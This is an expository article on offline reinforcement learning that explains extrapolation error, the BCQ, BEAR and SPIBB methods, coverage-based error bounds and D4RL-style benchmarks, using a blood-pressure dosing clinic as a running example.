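# Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning and safe policy improvement

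## Learning from a fixed record of decisions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making policy on a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, with no new interaction during training. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this suits simulated robots better than clinical trials, recommendation systems or online teaching, because in those settings people are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and a half-trained program that experiments on real patients can harm them. But hospitals and companies keep logs of what they have done, and offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a better policy from those logs.

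Learning from a log is difficult because the log contains outcomes only for the decisions that were made. The standard remedy is behavior regularization, which keeps the learned policy close to the behavior that produced the log.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a clinic treats high blood pressure. At each monthly visit, a doctor reads the patient's pressure and history (the state, $s$) and prescribes a standard or double dose (the action, $a$). At the next visit, the clinic records the new state $s'$ and a reward $r$, say 1 if the pressure is in range and 0 if not. The log is a collection of these records $(s, a, r, s')$. The usual formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. This assumption can fail for real records, for instance when the doctor reacted to something nobody wrote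 down.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the clinic effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ visits ahead, and the best possible return is 10. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$.

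The Q-function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

A Bellman backup turns this equation into an update. Suppose a patient got the double dose, the reward was 1, and the current estimate for the patient's next state is 6. The backup moves the estimate for the first state and the double dose towards $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. If the expectations are exact and every state-action pair has its own table entry, each round of backups multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the true Q-function.

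Large problems need a neural network or some other fitted function in place of the table, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result that repeated backups can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter family of functions that contains the right answer. Each round fits a target built from the previous round's estimate, and that target may lie outside the family. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, which requires the backup of every function in the family to be in the family too. Enlarging the family does not necessarily help, because a larger family can violate this condition more severely than a smaller one.

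Most of the deep-learning methods for continuous control alternate between two fitted objects. In the version that Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the critic $Q_\psi$ learns by minimizing the squared Bellman error over recorded transitions,

$$\big(r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s',a') - Q_\psi(s,a)\big)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s'),$$

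where $\bar Q$ is usually a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target steady. The actor $\pi_\theta$ then shifts towards actions with higher $Q_\psi(s,a)$. The critic re-estimates values for the changed actor, and the loop repeats.

### When the learner cannot act

Suppose the critic overrates the double dose for frail patients. Online, the actor starts prescribing it, the patients do badly, and the new records lower the estimate. Offline, there are no new records to correct it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to a mismatch in training: the critic trains on actions from the log, but its targets use actions from the actor. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates, it tends to find actions whose estimates are too high. If in the example above the actor picks an unrecorded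 action at $s'$ and the critic wrongly rates it at 10, the target for the first visit rises from 6.4 to 10, the value of perfect control forever. This is extrapolation error, and here it affects the estimate of an action that the log does contain. The states in the backup always come from the log, so during training the mismatch concerns only actions. Once in use, the policy may also bring patients into states that the log hardly covers.

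One way to avoid the problem is to estimate no values at all. Behavior cloning fits a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood,

$$\hat\pi_b = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

and ignores the rewards. A common variant clones only the episodes with the highest returns.

Cloning mediocre doctors produces a mediocre policy, because cloning has no way to prefer one doctor's choices over another's. Offline reinforcement learning can in principle do better than anyone in the log, through what *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls stitching. If some recorded paths lead from A to B and others from B to C, a learner can assemble a route from A to C that no record contains. In the clinic, one doctor may be good at bringing blood pressure down and another at keeping it down, though no patient saw both. Backups carry the value of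 the second doctor's choices back through the states that both doctors' records share.

### Measuring the distance from the log

The behavior policy $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the data. Several doctors with different habits may have contributed to the log, so Wu and colleagues define $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ as the frequency of action $a$ among the records in state $s$, which is well defined for any number of doctors. The learner rarely knows $\pi_b$ exactly and often substitutes the cloned policy $\hat\pi_b$.

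The baseline policy $\pi_0$ is the trusted policy that a new policy $\pi$ must not perform worse than. It is usually the behavior policy, but it could be a written protocol that the doctors followed loosely. Safe policy improvement means that $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_0) - \zeta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small tolerance $\zeta$.

The other definitions compare a policy $\pi$ with the data. Two of them use $d^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends on the state-action pair $(s,a)$, and $d^D(s,a)$, that pair's share of the dataset.

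| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Support of $\pi_b$ in state $s$ | $\{a : \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0\}$ | Which actions the recorded behavior ever takes there |
| Density ratio | $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)$, or $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ | How over-represented an action or pair is under $\pi$, relative to the data |
| Coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ | $\max_{s,a}\, d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ | The worst shortage of data anywhere $\pi$ goes (larger means poorer coverage) |
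| KL divergence | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \tfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\big]$ | The average logarithm of the density ratio |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\tfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\big] - 1$ | The average density ratio itself, less one |

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy favors an action that is rare in the data. Suppose the doctors give the double dose to 10% of patients in some state and the new policy gives it to half. The density ratio for the double dose is 5, the KL divergence is 0.51 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.78. If the doctors give it to only 1%, the ratio becomes 50, KL roughly triples to 1.61, and chi-squared grows almost fourteenfold to 24.25. If they never give it, the double dose lies outside the support and both divergences are infinite. KL never exceeds chi-squared,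 but chi-squared can be large even when KL is small. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes a factor of one half in its chi-squared divergence, so its values are half of those here.

Coverage matters because it enters the error bounds directly. A simple way to estimate a new policy's return is importance sampling, which weights each patient's whole history by the product of the action density ratios along it. If the ratio can reach 2 at each of 20 visits, the weight can reach $2^{20}$, about a million, and the data requirement in Jiang and Xie's bound grows in proportion. Estimating a Q-function avoids this explosion, since different histories pass through the same states and can share data. For one such method, which minimizes the Bellman error directly, they derive, up to a constant factor,

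$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of transitions, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return and $\mathcal{F}$ the family of candidate Q-functions, which must be Bellman complete. A policy with four times the coverage coefficient needs four times the data for the same accuracy. The bound gives no assurance about a policy that visits even one pair missing from the data, though refined versions relax this when the Q-functions have known structure.

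Coverage also affects how cloning compares with offline reinforcement learning. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares bounds on how far each falls short of the best policy, for finitely many states and returns of at most 1. The bounds depend on the coverage coefficient $C^*$ of the best policy, the number of states $|S|$, the effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and the number of transitions $N$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is $(C^*-1)H/2 + |S|H/N$ for cloning and $\sqrt{C^*|S|H/N} + C^*|S|H/N$ for a learner that lowers its estimates where data are thin. More data shrink both terms of the learner's bound but only the second term of cloning's. Cloning's first term is zero only when the log comes from a perfect expert, so that $C^* = 1$. In that case, no learner can guarantee a better rate than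 cloning without further assumptions about the environment.

### D4RL and its successors

Testing a learned policy raises the original problem again, because its value on a real system is unknown until somebody deploys it. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 advertising competition that scored entries from logged data alone. Although the dataset was enormous, the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Their benchmark, D4RL, therefore pairs each fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator meant only for testing the finished policy.

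Its best-known tasks make three simulated bodies run: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". The datasets differ in who collected them:

- Random: a policy with random initial parameters.
- Medium: a policy from online training that the researchers stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything recorded during training up to the medium level, hence a mixture of many policies.
- Medium-expert: expert and inferior data in equal amounts.

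Combining three bodies with four types of data gives twelve datasets, which *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls the most widely used benchmark in the field. There are also pure expert datasets, including some for Adroit, a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand. AntMaze tests stitching by requiring a four-legged robot to cross a maze for a single reward at the goal.

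The mixtures matter most for behavior regularization, because a policy that stays close to a mixture also stays close to its worse half. Fu and colleagues expected such methods to struggle on this data. In their tests, algorithms mostly did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data alone, except on the hopper task.

D4RL reports a normalized score,

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}},$$

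so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. A score can exceed 100, since the expert is a particular trained policy or controller and need not be optimal. A good score may also owe something to trial and error, as researchers have often chosen an algorithm's settings by running candidates in the simulator, which a clinic could not do.

In 2026 D4RL is still the default benchmark, though its original software is no longer maintained. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerated its tasks on current simulators. Scores on the old and new data are not always comparable, and behavior cloning, for example, scores higher on the new AntMaze data. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes D4RL as the standard suite for continuous control and notes that recent work has also adopted OGBench. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has 85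 datasets in eight types of environment and scores policies by how often they reach a given goal. Its longest task takes at least about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 for D4RL's AntMaze. The datasets have no rewards, so researchers who want ordinary offline reinforcement learning fix one goal and label the transitions with rewards for it, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) does.

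Cloning does better on these benchmarks than its theoretical ceiling suggests. On the regenerated expert data for the robot hand, Younis and colleagues measured cloning scores from 104 to 132. On AntMaze, cloning averaged 47, compared with 32 for conservative Q-learning and 73 for AWAC, a method that clones good actions more heavily than bad ones. They took each method's settings unchanged from a public library, and settings greatly affect the results. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets and found that none dominates. Cloning the best episodes came first on Atari games, with plain cloning second, and both ranked near the middle in continuous control. The winner on a small benchmark can also differ from the overall winner. This happened in about 24% of cases when Omi and colleagues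 drew random sets of twelve continuous-control datasets, as many as the standard D4RL locomotion suite contains.

On any of these benchmarks, a researcher can run the finished policy and measure its return. The clinic can only estimate the return from its log, and fewer records support that estimate as the new policy moves further from what the doctors did. How far can a policy depart from the recorded behavior before its estimated value becomes meaningless?

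## BCQ: choosing only among actions the data contain

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) provided early evidence of how badly estimated values can mislead an offline learner. In experiments with a one-legged hopper, DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, was trained offline on data that another DDPG agent had gathered. The offline agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data, even though DDPG is off-policy, meaning that its backups do not require data from the policy it is learning. The paper's remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), lets the learner choose only among actions that resemble recorded ones.

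### The same data, a worse policy

The experiment used three datasets:

- Final buffer: one agent trains online for a million steps, with heavy random noise (scale 0.5) added to its actions so that it tries many things. A new agent then trains on the whole record.
- Concurrent: two agents train side by side for a million steps. Only the first one acts, with mild noise (scale 0.1), and both learn from the same growing record.
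- Imitation: a fully trained agent collects a million steps of expert behavior, and a new agent trains on them.

The concurrent result is the most surprising of the three, because the passive agent fell far behind in every trial even though both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. They differed only in their starting networks and in which agent's actions generated the data. On the final buffer, the agent's value estimates were unstable and it performed poorly, even though the data were varied. On the expert data, the agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

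A larger dataset does not fix this. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a similar algorithm on expert data for the half-cheetah and varied the number of samples. Its actual returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and more samples did not close the gap.

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three causes. The first is absent data. If no frail patient in the log got the double dose, the network extrapolates the critic's estimate for that pair from other patients, and the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. The second is model bias. The backup uses the transition frequencies in the log in place of the true probabilities, so if three frail patients got the double dose and all three improved, it assigns improvement a probability of 1. The third is training mismatch. The critic's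 loss weights each pair by its frequency in the log, so a dose that doctors gave to 1% of patients gets 1% of the weight, even if the new policy gives it to half of them. Reweighting the loss can correct this mismatch only for pairs that the log contains.

### How small errors grow

Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, but it becomes overestimation when the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the standard and double doses are equally good for some patient, both worth 6, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 6.1 on average. With $m$ equally good actions and independent errors uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the maximum is too high by $\epsilon\,(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, a 1993 result that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) cite in *Deep Reinforcement Learning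 with Double Q-learning*. Ten actions would raise the excess from 0.1 to about 0.25. They also proved a bound that doesn't require independent errors. If the estimates for $m$ equally good actions average out to the true value across the actions but have mean squared error $C > 0$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever caused the errors.

Backups then pass the excess along. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Fujimoto and colleagues used, an excess of 0.1 at the next state makes the target for the current visit 0.099 too high. The visit before that inherits the 0.099, adds a new 0.1 from its own maximization, and ends up $0.99 \times 0.199 \approx 0.197$ too high. If this happens at every step, the total approaches

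$$0.1\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma \cdot 0.1}{1-\gamma} = 9.9.$$

With rewards of at most 1, the highest possible return at this discount factor is 100, so an error of 0.1 has grown to a tenth of that maximum. An equal excess everywhere would not change the ranking of actions, but in practice the excess varies between states and actions, and the backups spread false information about which states are worth reaching.

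This sum is finite, but the estimates in the hopper experiment sometimes grew without limit. For the estimates to diverge, the error must also grow with the estimate. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes a feedback loop in which this happens. An update that raises the estimate for a recorded pair also changes the network's output for similar inputs, including the unrecorded pair in the target. If the target rises by more than the estimate did, the gap between them widens and the next update is larger. The paper attributes the loop to the way networks without normalization layers extrapolate, and reports that the policy's actions moved to the extremes of their range as the values diverged.

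But compounding is probably not the whole explanation. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with a Q-learning algorithm and found the same gap between active and passive agents. The passive agent strongly overestimated values in only about 12 of the games. On four representative games, they then computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's networks, so both agents trained towards the same targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned only on the easiest games. In another test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data the original kept generating. The copy started out as good as the original, but its performance then collapsed.

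Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the problem starts with the network's inaccurate value estimates for rarely taken actions, and that backups amplify it. A policy that acts on these estimates fails even if they are never used in a training target. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, the performance gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% the gap vanished. An offline learner has no data from its own actions, but it can exclude the poorly estimated actions both in the backup and when selecting actions.

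### What holds exactly in small problems

Fujimoto and colleagues first analyze this idea for finitely many states and actions, with a table in place of the network. The dataset, or batch, $\mathcal{B}$ defines an imaginary decision process whose transition probabilities $p_{\mathcal B}(s' \mid s,a)$ are the observed frequencies. If the batch lacks a state-action pair, taking that action in that state ends the episode with a reward equal to the table's initial entry for the pair. Ordinary Q-learning on the batch finds the best policy for this imaginary process (their Theorem 1). For example, if the table starts at 10 for an unrecorded double dose, that entry stays at 10 throughout training, as if the dose were certain to earn that reward.

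Let $e(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal B}(s,a)$ be the true value of a policy minus its value in the imaginary process. Writing out both Bellman equations and subtracting gives a recursion:

$$e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - p_{\mathcal B}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big(r + \gamma V^\pi_{\mathcal B}(s')\big) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, e(s',a').$$

The first sum is the new error at this step, which is zero if the batch gives the correct transition probabilities. The second sum is the discounted error from later steps. It follows that a policy's values are correct for every possible reward function exactly when the batch gives the correct transition probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits (Lemma 1). The lemma covers every reward function because errors might cancel for a particular one.

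In a deterministic world, an action in a given state always has the same outcome, so one record is enough to determine the transition. By Theorem 2, extrapolation error is therefore zero exactly when the policy is batch-constrained, meaning that the batch contains every state-action pair the policy visits. Such a policy exists if the batch contains the starting state and is coherent, meaning that every recorded next state either ends the episode or appears in the batch as a state where an action was taken. Logs of complete episodes are always coherent.

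The learning rule needs only one change to ordinary Q-learning, a restriction on the maximum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal B} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Theorem 4 says that in a deterministic world with a coherent batch, this rule finds the best batch-constrained policy. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behavior in the record, and it can do better by stitching parts of different episodes together. The comparison is with the behavior as recorded. If the doctors very occasionally made an excellent choice that a finite log happens to miss, the best policy within the log could still fall short of theirs.

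Most of this no longer holds when outcomes are random. Suppose the double dose leads to a state worth 6 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 2 otherwise, so the true average is 5.2. If the log has three such cases, there is a 51% chance that all three led to the better state, in which case the backup uses 6. The value is then wrong even though the policy has stayed within the batch. The restricted maximum also favors actions whose few recorded outcomes were lucky, so the learned policy may do worse than the doctors. Lemma 1 still holds, but meeting its condition may take infinitely many records.

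*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) presents small problems in which this goes wrong. In one of them, the success rate of existing algorithms at first fell as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear and the algorithms backed up unreliable values from them. Only very large samples corrected this. The batch constraint does not prevent the problem, because it requires an action to be on record in a state but does not account for how rarely the state itself occurs. Liu and colleagues instead apply a threshold to the estimated frequency of the state and action together, and assign any pair below it a value of zero, the lowest possible.

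### From the table to continuous actions

When actions are real numbers, such as a robot's joint torques, almost no state or action recurs exactly. BCQ therefore allows actions similar to those recorded in similar states, rather than requiring an exact match. It generates them with a network $G$, which takes a state and produces random actions resembling the recorded ones. $G$ is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a recorded action into a short random code, and its decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. After training, the decoder can turn new random codes into plausible actions for a given state.

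For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, BCQ then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $n = 10$ candidate actions $a_i$ for the next state $s'$ from the generative model.
2. Shift each candidate slightly with a perturbation network, which trains to raise the critic's estimate but cannot move any component of the action by more than $\Phi$.
3. Score each shifted candidate with two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, giving the lower estimate a weight of $\lambda = 0.75$.
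4. Train both critics towards a target built from the best score:

$$r + \gamma \max_{i}\Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big].$$

In use, the policy draws ten candidates for the current state, shifts them, and takes the one that $Q_1$ rates highest.

The weighted minimum penalizes disagreement. If the critics assign one candidate values of 6 and 10, its score is $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 10 = 7$, which is lower than the score of a candidate with a value of 7.2 from both. Two separately initialized networks tend to disagree most where data are sparse, so the penalty should also steer the policy away from unfamiliar states, which the generative model cannot do.

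The settings $n$ and $\Phi$ determine how far BCQ can depart from the data. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the policy takes whatever action the generative model produces, which is behavior cloning. With many candidates and a $\Phi$ as wide as the action range, it can choose any action and becomes ordinary Q-learning. If $\Phi = 0$ and the generative model is perfect, the density ratio cannot exceed $n$, because an action is at most $n$ times as likely to appear among $n$ draws as in one. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased $\Phi$ on the expert data, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable.

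The BCQ paper also tested a method without a generative model. It trained ensembles of four and ten critics on the expert data, along with a policy trained to choose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. This stabilized the value estimates, but the policy did not stay with the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) simplified BCQ for problems with a short list of possible actions. A cloned policy gives each action's probability, and the learner considers only actions whose probability, divided by that of the most likely action, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If doctors choose the standard dose 90% of the time and the double dose 10%, the double dose has a ratio of 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 rules it out even if the patients who received it did well. The method reduces to Q-learning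 at $\tau = 0$ and to imitation at $\tau = 1$.

### What BCQ achieved

With the same settings throughout, BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy on all three original datasets for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, and its value estimates stayed stable. Only behavior cloning did better, and only on the pure expert data, where there is nothing to improve on. With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable after 750,000 updates on the half-cheetah's concurrent data, although the policy still performed well.

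A fourth dataset tested whether BCQ could improve on flawed behavior. An expert collected 100,000 steps, acting at random 30% of the time and adding substantial noise (scale 0.3) to its actions otherwise. Cloning, which reproduced these flaws, and the two standard reinforcement learning algorithms all did poorly. BCQ far outperformed the noisy demonstrator, using only the fixed dataset. The dataset was favorable, though, because most recorded actions were the expert's choice plus noise, so the learner only had to remove the noise.

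Liu and colleagues generated hopper data the same way and trained on it for longer. BCQ outperformed cloning and DDPG at first, then lost its gains as training continued. When they added one more filter, which discards the value of a next state if it is among the least familiar 2% of states in the data, performance no longer collapsed. So the weighted minimum alone had not kept BCQ from relying on values in poorly covered states.

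Atari tests of the simplified version suggest a limit on how far BCQ can improve on the agent that generated its data. The data were 10 million steps from one partly trained agent that explored randomly. Most of the algorithms tested, including some designed for offline use, failed to match that agent. BCQ did best, matching or exceeding the performance of the agent without exploration noise. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues liken this to robust imitation and call merely matching the noiseless agent "often unsatisfactory".

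### BEAR: the support of the data instead of their distribution

Ten candidates may not include a good action if good actions are rare in the data. An action that the doctors choose 10% of the time appears among ten draws with probability 65%, but one they choose 1% of the time appears with probability under 10%. Kumar and colleagues argue that this keeps BCQ too close to the behavior policy, and they propose a support constraint instead. Under this constraint, a policy must give zero probability to any action with $\pi_b(a \mid s) < \epsilon$, but it may divide probability among the remaining actions regardless of how often the doctors chose each one.

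Suppose that in one state the doctors give 10% of patients the double dose, which is worth 8, and the rest the standard dose, which is worth 5. Their average is 5.3. A policy whose KL divergence from theirs may not exceed 0.1 can give the double dose to about 26% of patients, for an average of 5.8. Under a support constraint with a threshold of 5%, a policy can give everyone the double dose, for an average of 8. The two constraints differ most when the behavior is random, because a policy close to random behavior is also nearly random, even though such data cover every action well and may show clearly which is best.

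*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this limit. If the KL divergence from the behavior policy is at most $2\epsilon$, for a small number $\epsilon$, the return can exceed the behavior policy's by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound is loose. In the clinic, where no return exceeds 10, it can rule out an otherwise possible return only if the permitted divergence is below 0.005.

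The case for the looser constraint depends on what determines the critic's error. Kumar and colleagues expect a flexible network to fit all adequately recorded actions about equally well, so that favoring a less common one costs little accuracy. Their main theorem then describes a trade-off. For a set $\Pi$ of permitted policies, the eventual shortfall from the best possible return is, up to a constant factor, at most

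$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, C(\Pi)\,\bar\Delta \;+\; \frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the largest Bellman error over permitted actions, averaged over the recorded states. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far permitted policies can move from the recorded states, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the largest loss in a single backup from forbidding the best action. Enlarging $\Pi$ raises $C(\Pi)$ and lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$. In a small grid world where the recorded behavior mostly moved toward the wrong corner, unrestricted backups spread large errors from poorly covered cells to well covered ones. Backups that only evaluated the recorded behavior limited this spread but could not produce a policy that reached the goal. A support constraint did better than either.

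The resulting algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), replaces BCQ's sampled candidates with a trained actor, which can concentrate on a good action however rarely it occurs. The actor maximizes the critics' estimates subject to a limit of 0.05 on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a few actions $x$ of its own and a few actions $y$ from a model of the behavior policy:

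$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x') + \operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y') - 2\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y).$$

Each average runs over all pairs of sampled actions of the kind shown. The kernel $k$ is near 1 for similar actions and falls towards 0 for distant ones. With many samples, MMD detects any difference between two distributions, so it would also act as a distribution constraint. With only four or five, it can hardly distinguish a bell curve from a flat distribution over the same range, and BEAR relies on this insensitivity. Four samples worked slightly better than ten.

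Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on a million steps each of random, mediocre and near-optimal data. On mediocre data it consistently beat an unconstrained algorithm and BCQ, which often did little better than cloning. It also learned well on both random and near-optimal data, while the other two algorithms each failed on one of them. The unconstrained algorithm often did well on random data and failed on optimal data, which is evidence for the account of extrapolation error, since random behavior leaves no action outside the support. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint worked well on the half-cheetah but gave worse results on the hopper and walker, even after extensive tuning.

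These results are weaker evidence for the support argument than they seem, because it is doubtful that BEAR enforces a support constraint. Wu and colleagues found that BEAR almost never met its MMD limit during training. *BRAC+* (2021) shows that MMD can assign a low penalty to actions outside the data when the recorded behavior has several separate clusters. If half the doctors give a low dose and half a high one, for example, a medium dose is fairly close to both. Methods that model the support more carefully depend on the quality of the model, and Mao and colleagues regard this dependence as the methods' main weakness. Their own method permits any action within a small distance of a recorded one and needs no model of the behavior.

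How much the distinction matters also depends on the data. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, built a maze in which the recorded behavior was consistent in narrow corridors and erratic in wide rooms. Methods that applied the same strength of distribution constraint in every state either copied the erratic behavior and got stuck in the rooms or, with a weaker constraint, hit the corridor walls. A version that approximated a support constraint reached the goal 80% of the time. They note, however, that distribution constraints have given better results than support constraints on the standard D4RL tasks, where the variability of the behavior differs little between states.

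Rare states are also a problem for BEAR. A second theorem bounds $C(\Pi)$ under the support constraint, but the bound contains $1/f(\epsilon)$, where $f(\epsilon)$ is how often the behavior policy visits the rarest state that a permitted policy can reach. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.1 and a rarest state that makes up 1% of visits, the bound allows $C(\Pi)$ to be almost 9,000 times its value for the behavior policy alone. Liu and colleagues object that the algorithm does not control $f(\epsilon)$. A policy that makes ten choices in a row, each of which the doctors make 10% of the time, satisfies the constraint at every visit, yet the doctors would produce that sequence only once in ten billion histories. The states it leads to may have almost no data. To detect this, an algorithm has to consider how often each state and action appear together in the log.

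## SPIBB: copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) starts by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the log. When a pair has few records, the new policy keeps the baseline's exact probability for that action, and the algorithm optimizes only the remaining choices. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, had in mind applications such as clinical tests and crop management, where a treatment's outcome may take years to appear and a bad policy can stay in use all that time. They therefore wanted a guarantee before deployment that the new policy would not be appreciably worse than the current one.

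### Earlier routes to safe improvement

Many different environments could have produced the same log, and a new policy may beat the baseline in some of them and lose in others. Let $J(\pi, M)$ be the return of $\pi$ in a decision process $M$. Laroche and colleagues state the goal as the percentile criterion, which they take from 2010 work by Delage and Mannor:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[J(\pi,M)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{M}\big(J(\pi,M) \ge J(\pi_0,M) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

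Both the average and the probability are taken over possible processes $M$, weighted by how plausible each one is given the log. With $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the processes in which the new policy performs more than 0.1 worse than the baseline can have a total probability of at most 5%. No efficient way to solve this problem is known, so practical methods solve an easier one.

An early idea was to make each change small. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, can be worse than the current policy by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the estimates, or 18 times the error when $\gamma = 0.9$. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, which only mixes in a little of the greedy policy $\pi'$:

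$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

The right $\alpha$ depends on the policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$, how much better the actions of $\pi'$ are than those of $\pi$, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$ so they lie between 0 and the largest reward $R$. If $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ raises the return by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. In the clinic, where $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an advantage of 0.1 gives $\alpha = 0.0025$. The new policy would follow $\pi'$ at one visit in 400, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The step has to be small because the advantage is averaged over the old policy's states, and a larger step would bring patients into different states.

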